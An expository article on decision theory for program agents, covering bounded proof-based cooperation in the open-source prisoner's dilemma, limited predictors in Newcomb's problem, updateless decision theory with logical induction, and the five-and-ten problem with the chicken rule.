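DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the names turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that CUPOD cooperates, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets −1.

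Both programs miss a true statement however large their shared budget is. Each statement is true only because the other program's search fails. CUPOD(10) also missed a true statement when it faced an unconditional defector, but a larger budget let it find the proof.

The team developed the Lean version of this work, about 159,000 lines of code, in about two months. Claude models wrote most of it, using definitions and statements the researchers designed. Lean checked every theorem, so a reader needs to trust only ten definitions and an existing logic library.

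These matches are easy to get wrong by hand. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that at large budgets it defects against everyone. This is because a proof that DIMCID will defect makes it trivially true that its cooperation would imply the opponent's defection.

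### The cost of proving that a search failed

DUPOC could have cooperated with CUPOD if it had been able to prove that CUPOD's search would fail. Such a proof exists for any fixed search budget, because there are only finitely many texts to check, but it may be longer than DUPOC's own budget allows.

This has to happen with AntiBot, which defects because its search fails. Suppose a proof of at most k characters showed that the search fails and that AntiBot therefore defects. AntiBot searches for proofs of this kind, so it would find the proof and cooperate, contradicting the proof. Any proof that AntiBot's search fails must therefore be longer than k characters.

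The same difficulty affects programs that don't contradict themselves. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). Against DUPOC(k), it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. A person can see this at once, but DUPOC needs a proof of at most k characters that no proof of at most k characters identifies DUPOC as CUPOD.

A person reading the code assumes that the system doesn't prove falsehoods. A proof within the system can't rely on that assumption, because contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. Proving that the search fails therefore also proves that the system contains no contradiction of up to about k characters. If such a proof fits into DUPOC's budget, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 3, and its opponent gets −1.

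Nobody knows whether the proof fits within the budget. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of the shortest proof that a system has no contradiction of length n. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that this length is at least n^ε for some ε above 0. Pudlák later showed that in Peano Arithmetic it is at most a polynomial in n. If n is a million, a proof of length √n would have a thousand characters and one of length n² would have a trillion. For some other systems the upper limit is proportional to n, but even then the proof might not fit, since a proof of 2k characters is too long for a budget of k.

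The two programs may also use different systems. Pudlák conjectures that for every system there is a stronger one such that the original needs more than polynomially many characters, as n grows, to prove that the stronger one has no contradiction of length n or less. Proving this conjecture would show that P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that, with a gap like this, the proof could only rule out contradictions much shorter than itself. A program with a weak system could then need an enormous budget to show that a search in a stronger one had failed.

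The open question also affects PrudentBot, because PrudentBot also checks that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. Against DUPOC, this extra check requires a proof that DUPOC's search fails. The original PrudentBot had no budget limit and used a stronger formal system for this check. Duclaux and colleagues defined a version with a budget of k for each of the two checks. Against DUPOC or a copy of itself, this version cooperates if the proofs of failure fit within the budget. Otherwise, both programs defect. Giving the extra check a much larger budget might solve the problem, since the known upper limit is only polynomial.

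### Equilibria and populations

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against a copy of itself. They determined the outcomes of 69, and the other nine depend on whether proofs of failure fit within the budget. To see how much this matters, they analysed a game with eight of the programs, first assuming that these proofs fit and then that they don't, using the same payoffs as above.

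The eight programs were DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and four programs that simulate their opponents. One of the simulating programs, DBot, checks what its opponent does against an unconditional defector and then does the opposite. DUPOC defects in that test, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove that its own proof search fails in the test. DUPOC's match with another simulating program, EBot, also depends on whether it can find this proof. In both matches, DUPOC gets 2 if the proof fits within its search limit and 3 if it doesn't.

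The team listed the equilibria and then simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mix of programs. A program became more common if it earned more than the population average.

| | Proofs of failure don't fit | Proofs of failure fit |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of equilibria | 3 | 5 |
| Chance of mutual cooperation in each group | 100%, 61%, 0% | 100%, 61%, 52%, 29%, 0% |
| Populations that reached full cooperation | 1,000 | 959 |
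| Populations still at full defection at the end | 0 | 41 |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium under both answers, but few or no populations end there. If proofs of failure don't fit within the limit, both players use DUPOC at least one time in nine in every fully cooperative equilibrium. DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. Most populations end up as a mixture of DUPOC, unconditional cooperators and a program that copies what its opponent does to an unconditional cooperator. Of these three, only DUPOC can resist every program in the set by itself, because exploiters can invade a population made up entirely of either of the others.

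Fewer populations reach full cooperation when programs can prove more. One likely reason is that DUPOC then earns less from DBot and EBot, so it spreads more slowly early on.

The results also depend on which programs are available. In one test, the researchers assumed that proofs of failure don't fit within the search limit and added two programs, one that defects only against DUPOC and another that defects only against CUPOD. Full cooperation then emerged in 97.5% of populations. The program that targets DUPOC cooperates with unconditional defectors, which helps those defectors compete with DUPOC. The payoffs don't include a penalty for the computation used in searching, which would put DUPOC at a disadvantage.

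In further simulations, programs received only a blurred signal of which opponent they faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. In one case, the required probability was 80% and the signal was based on how programs behave. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. This sharp threshold also assumes that proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, cooperation still emerges when the signal is clear, but when the required probability is high, cooperation can also appear at some lower levels of clarity and then disappear as the signal improves.

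### Could real programs do this?

An exhaustive proof search takes far too long. With 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 50 characters. Oesterheld has argued that simulation is more efficient for this reason.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs check the texts. If both DUPOCs try the known proof of their cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Real theorem provers also use rules of thumb to search where a proof seems likely.

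This is a good answer for searches that succeed, but a search that fails still has to check every candidate proof. A practical DUPOC would have to give up early, so it would miss some proofs that fit its budget. It would still be safe from exploitation, because it would cooperate only if it had a valid proof. But the result against CUPOD might change, since its proof assumes that both programs find every proof within their budgets.

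Trying a known proof first also requires some coordination, because the proof has to suit both programs, but this is less demanding than submitting identical code. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions doing something similar with a "cooperative affidavit". Each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. They inspect each other and sign a document that explains why, given these policies, both will cooperate. By reading it, each institution learns that the other will cooperate, as its policy requires, even though the document isn't a contract and can't be enforced.

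In 2022 the same authors conjectured that two DUPOCs with a well-designed search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues didn't test this in their Lean work. They proved what the programs would do without running the searches, which they describe as computationally impractical.

It may also be hard to prove anything useful about real software. DUPOC's supporters can argue that it gives programmers a reason to write legible code, but only if those programmers expect to meet DUPOC and are able to rewrite their programs. DUPOC would probably defect most of the time against existing software, including against many programs that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

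The remaining objection is that nobody knows how large k has to be. The theorem shows that a threshold exists, but its value depends on the formal system and how it encodes proofs. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

The guaranteed threshold could be very high. Suppose Ψ(k) refers to proofs of up to (log₂ k)² characters, and the length of a check is the 16th power of the proof's length. The check alone could then be (log₂ k)³² characters long, which drops below k only when k is greater than about 10⁷⁷. If the check is only a small multiple of the proof's length, as Critch expects, the threshold could be far lower.

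For DUPOC, a programmer can deal with this uncertainty by choosing an enormous budget. Writing 10¹⁰⁰ in binary takes only 333 digits, so the proof of cooperation gets slightly longer, and a search that starts in the right place will still find it quickly. If the budget is still too small, two copies defect and get 0 each, but no opponent can exploit them.

A larger budget helps CUPOD against simple defectors but eventually makes two copies of it defect against each other. The proof that an unconditional defector defects is probably much shorter than the proof that two CUPODs do, so there may be a range of budgets at which CUPOD catches simple defectors and still cooperates with its copy. But without an explicit threshold, a programmer can't tell where that range ends.

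## Being predicted by a system with less computing power

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have much less computing power than the player. This doesn't necessarily help the player, who can lose the million dollars by thinking for too long or by working out what the predictor did.

### The limited predictor problem

Suppose the player is a program, and the predictor runs a copy of it for at most N steps. If the copy chooses the opaque box alone within that time limit, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it. If the copy chooses both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The predictor also leaves it empty if the copy hasn't finished after N steps, because its default prediction is two-boxing.

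The payoff now depends on the agent's running time as well as its choice. An agent that finishes in time gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. A late agent gets nothing for one box and $1,000 for both.

A one-line program that always takes one box wins easily. The problem is harder for a general-purpose agent, which has to work out what each action leads to. It receives the source code of the whole problem, including the predictor's code and the agent's own. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if this agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Its success depends on how long the search takes compared with N.

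### Searching for a proof before time runs out

An agent succeeds if N is large enough and it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine in one step whether a given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the oracle can replace the whole search. The agent then runs for only a short time, with a provable upper limit. If N is above that limit and the predictor can also follow the agent's questions to the oracle, there is a proof that the predictor will be right, so the agent takes one box.

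An agent without an oracle may try every possible proof, starting with the shortest. This can fail no matter how large N is. A number is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the number can print it. If N is random in this sense, the predictor's code has to contain N in full, and any proof about the predictor has to quote that code.

For example, a random N of about a billion has 30 binary digits, so the proof must be longer than that. The agent first has to check every text with fewer than 30 binary digits, and there are more than a billion of these, so it runs out of time before it reaches the proof. Doubling N doesn't help, because it adds a digit to the proof and so doubles the number of texts to check.

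This failure is caused by the order in which the agent searches for proofs. An agent that tried the right proof early might finish in time, just as two DUPOCs can finish quickly if they start with a known proof. But a general-purpose agent usually doesn't know which proof to try.

An agent that keeps track of its own running time can succeed when N is large but has a short definition. It looks for proofs that taking one box yields $1,000,000 if the agent finishes within T steps. For each proof length, T is an upper limit on how long the agent runs if it finds a proof of that length. In one version, T grows so fast that a proof of 1,000 characters could allow 10^(10^1000) steps. The number 10^10^10^4 takes only ten characters to write, yet a predictor with that N would not reach its time limit before the agent finished.

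No physical predictor could run for so many steps, so the result applies only in principle. It is also unclear whether the agent has to mention its running time explicitly. An agent that left it out might find an equivalent proof, but nobody has shown that this proof would be short.

| Agent | N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a halting oracle | Above the agent's provable running time | Takes one box in time |
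| Checks all proofs in order of length | Large and algorithmically random | Runs out of time |
| Tracks its own running time | Very large, with a short definition | Takes one box in time |

### If the predictor falls back on one-boxing

In the original problem, an agent never gains by giving the same answer later. It can gain by doing so if the predictor fills the opaque box whenever it runs out of time.

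| | Finishes in time | Late, fallback is two-boxing | Late, fallback is one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The best plan is now to waste N steps and then take both boxes. The agent doesn't need to know N exactly, since it can count to any number that is certainly larger, so choosing N at random doesn't protect the predictor. The agent that checked every proof in order now does well by accident, because it runs out of time and gets at least $1,000,000.

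If the predictor runs out of time and uses its default guess, an agent that is still deciding can no longer affect the prediction, so it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whichever default the predictor uses. Late agents that recognize this will take both boxes, so only a default of two-boxing predicts them correctly. A predictor designed for accuracy should therefore use that default, although this penalizes slow agents that would have taken one box.

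The predictor could also use a random fallback that fills the box with probability r. A late agent that takes both boxes then gets $1,000,000 × r + $1,000 on average. If r is 0.99, that is $991,000, which is less than an agent gets by taking one box in time. Stalling is the best plan only if r is above 0.999. However, when r is 0.99, an agent that always takes both boxes would still gain $990,000 by stalling, because it would get only $1,000 if the predictor finished in time.

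### Agent simulates predictor

An agent can also lose the million when neither side runs out of time. In a problem that Gary Drescher devised, the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full. The argument that it will take both boxes goes as follows:

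1. Before choosing, the agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. The agent treats this as a settled fact that is equally certain whichever action it considers.
3. With the contents settled, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes.
5. The predictor understands how the agent decides, so it can work out steps 1 to 4 without a simulation.
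6. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The prediction is correct, and so is the agent's simulation of it. But an agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

The argument depends on step 2. Let F₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and F₂ the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Taking one box yields more on average if F₁ − F₂ exceeds 0.001. An agent that expects the predictor to be right 99% of the time has F₁ − F₂ = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. After the simulation, F₁ and F₂ are either both 0 or both 1, so the difference is 0. The predictor's forecast still depends on how the agent decides, but the agent's calculation no longer includes that dependence.

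The agent could choose not to run the simulation, but it benefits only if the predictor can foresee that choice. An agent that computes everything it can before deciding won't make that choice.

A participant in the forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* believes Drescher's problem is a simplified version of a bargaining game. A person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the person knows the agent will predict their number and make the best reply, they can write 9. The agent then writes 1, although two players with equal bargaining power might have got 5 each.

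### When the agent can trust the predictor

A version with proofs shows that computing power isn't the only thing that matters. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the first action it finds such a proof for.

Suppose the agent uses Peano Arithmetic, while the predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove more. The predictor's search has a length limit, so the agent can trace every step and prove what the predictor will do. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor can prove all this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

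If the agent reasons in ZFC with a limit on proof length, and the predictor reasons in Peano Arithmetic, the agent takes one box. ZFC can prove that every theorem of Peano Arithmetic is true, so the agent can prove that the predictor will be right and that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof that taking both yields $1,001,000, because that payoff would require a wrong prediction.

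The reasoning of the agent that uses Peano Arithmetic is worrying, although one could defend it because the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent can prove that taking one box would yield nothing and can't prove that doing so would yield the million, even though an agent that predictably took one box would get the million.

### Is the problem fair?

No decision procedure can do well on every problem, because a problem can reward any feature of an agent. For example, a problem might pay only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Chris Leong, who started the forum discussion, considers a proposal that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, or on predictions of that decision, and not on how the agent reaches it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. Leong doubts that Drescher's version is, because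 the predictor may be wrong about an agent whose algorithm is too complex.

Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems: one-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. Drescher's problem belongs to none of them, and the participant left open whether a better class would include it.

The argument for calling it fair is based on a long series of these games, in which the predictor knows what happened in the earlier ones. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor learns to expect that, whatever the agent's source code. The outcome then depends only on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions.

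A sceptic might reply with a predictor that consists of one line, "predict two-boxing", and a comment claiming that it makes this prediction only because the agent will take both boxes. No agent should give up $1,000 to try to influence that program. Taking one box becomes worthwhile somewhere between this program and a good simulation of the agent.

It seems reasonable to distinguish the two cases by asking whether a different policy would have changed the prediction. The single-line program would have made the same prediction whatever the agent's policy, so taking both boxes is right. Drescher's predictor would have filled the box for an agent that reliably took only one, so we can't dismiss the agent's loss as bad luck.

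Some participants thought it mattered little whether the problem was fair. One argued that there is no reason to exclude the problem if an agent can solve it without doing worse on others. Leong's first intuition was that such an agent would do worse elsewhere. The participant replied that an agent could first identify the type of problem and then use whichever decision theory suits that type. This is still difficult in practice, because the agent has to identify the problem before it computes the predictor's output.

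### Updateless decision theory

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its latest information. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes several versions. In the first, the agent evaluates each action separately using its original beliefs. In a later one, it chooses a complete policy for all possible observations, which helps it coordinate its choices across situations.

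The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

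In Drescher's problem, the information that harms the agent comes from a computation instead of an observation. We can change the mugging in the same way by replacing the coin with the trillionth binary digit of π. A player who can't compute the digit may consider both outcomes equally likely, while a player who has computed it knows that one of them is impossible.

It is hard to say what an agent believed "before" it knew a mathematical fact. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such a time, because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth from the start. If a statement about a digit of π is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be at least as confident in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. An updateless agent needs a theory that lets it be uncertain about facts it hasn't worked out.

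### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides such a theory by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 30% that day. A separate process slowly produces proved theorems, and the reasoner usually has to set prices before a proof arrives.

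Traders buy and sell these shares, and each trader is a strategy that some reasonably fast program can compute. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a reasoner always gives a 50% probability that the nth decimal digit of π is a 7. For each new digit, a trader could sell a share for 50 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader would pay out 10 cents per share on average and keep 40 cents, so its profits would grow without limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so if there is no quick way to predict the digits, the inductor's probabilities for distant digits settle at about 10%, long before it can compute them.

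Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable algorithm that meets this condition. They also proved that logical inductors learn to have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs and to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't decide what to think about or how to act. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't establish how good its beliefs are on any particular day.

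### Policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses the inductor's early beliefs to decide how to use its later ones. An agent with time to run the inductor for n days proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the inductor until an early day, f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. With the beliefs of that day, it estimates how well each available policy would do and selects the best. Here, a policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs on day n and returns an action.
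3. It runs the inductor until day n, gives the resulting beliefs to the selected policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent picks a policy at random on rare occasions that the early beliefs can't predict. This lets it learn what happens under policies it would otherwise never try.

In Drescher's problem with n = 1,000,000, suppose the predictor runs its own inductor for 100 days and the agent selects its policy on day 20, before it knows the prediction. If the agent's beliefs are good enough, it expects the predictor to work out which policy it has selected, so it expects a full box if it selects a policy of taking one box. By day 1,000,000 the agent knows exactly what the predictor did, but it still follows its policy, takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

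The best policy also depends on how the predictor turns its forecast into a payment. If it fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take one box, the agent can take both boxes with a probability of just under 5%, which adds almost $50 to its average payoff. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the predicted chance of taking one box, each percentage point of two-boxing costs the agent about $10,000 and gains it only $10, so the agent does best by always taking one box.

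### Choosing the early stage

If the agent selects its policy too late, it already knows the prediction and chooses to take both boxes. The predictor may also be unable to run such a long selection process itself, although it may still work out how the process will end. If the agent selects too early, its beliefs may be so poor that it picks a bad policy. It might not even understand that the predictor responds to its choice.

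The table compares three rules for choosing the early stage. Day 100 is an illustrative choice for when beliefs become sensible. Nobody has shown how many days a logical inductor needs to reach that point.

| Early stage f(n) | Selection day when n = 1,000,000 | Selects before a predictor that stops on day 100? | n at which the selection day reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | About 20 | Yes | About 10³⁰ |
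| Fourth root of n | About 32 | Yes | 100,000,000 |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | No | 10,000 |

A slower-growing rule lets the agent handle weaker predictors, but the agent then needs far more computing power before it selects sensible policies. With the logarithmic rule, the agent in the example selects its policy early enough to influence the predictor, but on this assumption its beliefs on day 20 are still unreliable. A proof that the agent eventually succeeds would be of little practical use if it succeeds only when n reaches 10³⁰.

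The same trade-off arises in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. The agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n). If it selects a policy earlier, it also pays for digits that are easier to compute, but it has to take seriously other possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it doesn't explain how to choose f.

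Sometimes an agent has the harmful information from the start. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it doesn't know whether it exists, it can select a policy of planting. If its starting assumptions include facts about itself, it can infer that it exists before it selects a policy, and it then sees no reason to plant. The creator foresees this and doesn't run it.

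Careful timing doesn't solve every problem either. In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 points for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as part of a random experiment, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches an argument from Löb's theorem that the agent eventually stops crossing except in these experiments. As long as f(n) keeps growing, a slower rule only delays this. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking the case where a trader with most of the market's initial wealth favours crossing. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt because of the proof, but agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

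### Objections and later replies

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like these at the start and decide then what to do. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage, in which the agent uses even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. With the logarithmic rule and n = 1,000,000, the agent would make this extra choice on about day 4.

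Martín Soto, who had worked on a similar idea with Demski, replied that extra stages protect better against harmful information but also give very poor beliefs more control. He argued that no general rule can avoid this trade-off, because to know which facts to ignore, an agent must have already thought about them or have been lucky in its starting beliefs.

In 2019 Demski himself pointed to a related weakness. An agent that selects its policy early can avoid a hasty final choice by selecting a policy of thinking for longer first. But it will select that policy only if its early beliefs correctly reflect how unreliable they are, and logical induction gives essentially no guarantee of this. Demski also concluded that the approach doesn't explain how several updateless agents could coordinate, since each would want to settle its policy before the others.

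Wyeth objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because of an early mistake about mathematics. He suggests that an agent could instead choose its commitments with evidential decision theory, using everything it knows at the time. Such an agent should do well on Newcomb-like problems that it anticipates.

In Drescher's problem, this agent would have to commit to taking one box before it simulated the predictor, and the predictor would have to be able to foresee the commitment. Wyeth recognises that his proposal doesn't remove the timing problem. If the agent can modify itself freely from the moment it starts running, it might make lasting commitments when it knows almost nothing.

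*In defense of open minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example of how a strange early belief can keep an agent from learning. Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to act on their latest information. On Earth, an updateless agent may refuse counterfactual muggings forever to earn a reward in a world it now knows it doesn't live in.

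Demski considers a rule under which the agent keeps replacing its old beliefs with newer ones. At time t, it chooses the policy that looks best from the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), and f(t) increases without limit. The agent can still ignore recent information when that helps, but it eventually takes every fact into account. Demski presents the rule as one way to make updateless agents learn, without claiming that every rational agent must follow it.

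The rule makes a difference if the predictor asks for $100 every week based on a single coin toss. The original updateless agent pays forever, because it still gives equal weight to the world where the coin landed heads and it receives $10,000 a week. Under the new rule, the agent eventually accepts that the coin landed tails and stops paying.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the agent's possible selves bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500, the predictor will ask at most five times, and the bargain maximises the product of what the agent ends up with after heads and after tails. If the agent pays k times, that product is:

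(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k)

This is 4.2 million if the agent pays once, 6.15 million if it pays twice and 6.1 million if it pays three times. The agent therefore pays twice and then refuses. If it maximised the average of the two amounts instead, it would pay all five times and have nothing left after tails.

Soto objected that this doesn't remove the basic conflict, since in any single decision the agent either uses a piece of information or ignores it. He would rather study which kinds of information are likely to be harmful in the situations that real agents face. Demski replied that over a series of decisions an agent can do some of each, gaining part of the benefit of ignoring information without suffering the drawbacks forever.

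## Default estimates of the options one does not take

An agent chooses by comparing what each option would yield. If it can predict its own choice, it has to value the other options while knowing that it won't take them, and the usual ways of estimating a payoff can fail.

Evidential decision theory values an action by the average payoff in cases where the agent takes it. To find the probability of a payoff given an action, the agent divides the probability that both happen by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, both probabilities are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore requires an agent's model of the world to give every action a nonzero probability, even if the agent's actual policy is deterministic.

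An agent's estimate for an action it never takes is effectively a default, and a default that is too low can keep the agent from ever testing it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and starts with the belief that the $10 note is worth nothing. It takes the $5 note every time, so it never learns that it is wrong. If it had instead believed that the $5 note was worth $20, it would have discovered the mistake after taking the note once.

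*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that a logical inductor, the market-based reasoner described earlier, can repeat this error forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent would get nothing if it took $10. These conditional bets are void if the agent takes $5. The trader's bets set the market's estimate, so the agent takes $5. The trader then gets its money back and can make the same bets in the next round.

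### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can make this mistake even when it knows every relevant fact. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that has its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays $5 if the agent takes $5 and $10 if it takes $10.

```
Agent:
    search for proofs of
        "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"
    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y:
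        take $5
    otherwise:
        take $10
```

A proof that the agent gets $0 if it takes $10 may be possible, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent takes $5 instead, then "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes $10, it gets a million dollars".

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument uses Löb's theorem, as it did for two copies of DUPOC:

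1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find in time.
2. The agent finds it and takes $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of P is then true because the universe pays $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take $10.
4. So if P has such a proof, P is true, and the agent's formal system can show this from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. An agent with enough time finds the proof and takes $5.

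Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The error is in the agent's design, because the agent treats "if I take $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 note is worth. The formal system has made no error, since P is true.

A longer search therefore makes this agent worse off, because if it runs out of time before it finds the proof, it falls back on $10, the right choice. The result changes if the programmer swaps the two actions, so that the agent takes $10 when it proves that $10 yields more and otherwise falls back on $5.

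| Action after finding a proof | Fallback | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 | Take $10 | Takes $10 | Takes $5 |
| Take $10 | Take $5 | Takes $5 | Takes $10 |

With enough time, both agents take whichever note is not their fallback. The second agent does well only because the programmer happened to choose the worse note as its fallback. Choosing a suitable limit on proof length is no easier, since a programmer can't work it out from the universe's code alone. Slepnev (2011) calls such a limit "a magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

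### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that treats the two notes alike. It looks for any proof of what each note yields and takes the better one. If it checks short proofs first, it takes $10, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the universe's code. But a programmer could replace the universe with a much more complicated program that pays the same amounts. Proofs of the true payoffs would then be long, and the agent might find a spurious proof first, because a spurious proof can bypass most of the complicated code.

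In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly how the order of the proof search affects the choices of agents with a halting oracle, which tells them at once whether a proof exists. For each note, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which it can prove "if I take this note, I get this payoff". It then takes the note with the highest stored payoff.

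Suppose the agent tests $5 first for the $5 note and $0 first for the $10 note. If the system could prove that the agent leaves the $10 note, it could also prove that taking that note yields $0. The agent would then store $0 and take the $5 note. A proof that the agent leaves the $10 note would therefore make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

| First payoff tested for the $5 note | First payoff tested for the $10 note | Note the agent takes |
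|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | Whichever note its tie-breaking rule favours |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

Here too, a high default is safer than a low one, because starting with the highest possible payoff prevents the error. If the system proved that the agent leaves the $10 note, the agent would store $10 as its payoff. The agent would then take the note, contradicting the proof, which is impossible if the system is sound. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for an agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance, testing the highest payoff first for every option is the only order that guarantees the best choice.

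*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no proof for any policy, it defaults to the first policy in alphabetical order.

This method is reliable for an agent's own choices if the agent can prove what they lead to, but it is not reliable for judging other agents. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where High would yield 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", one can prove the statement "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3", even though Medium would yield 2. The method may therefore recommend Medium. It is hard to say what should determine the right answer. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as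 an agent that could have chosen High.

### Doing what one proves one will not do

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a more direct fix, known as the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

The agent would then have proved something false, so a sound system never produces such a proof. For the same reason, the system can't prove spurious payoffs. If it could prove both that taking $10 yields $0 and that taking it yields $10, it could prove that the agent doesn't take $10. Since it can't prove that, it can prove only the payoffs that follow from the universe's code. Slepnev showed that an agent with this rule also takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's code.

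The proof assumes a halting oracle. Without one, the agent has to stop checking at some point, and that limit must be high enough to cover every proof that the later search for payoffs might lead to.

Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code, and that the rule is hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could take any action to which it gives probability 0, but this may raise that probability only to an infinitesimal amount, too small to make the agent's estimates reliable.

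An agent may also reveal its choice in ways unrelated to proofs about its code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan shows the choice in advance. If the agent could use the scan as a premise, it could prove that it would leave the $10 note. The rule would then make it take the note, and the scan would no longer predict its choice.

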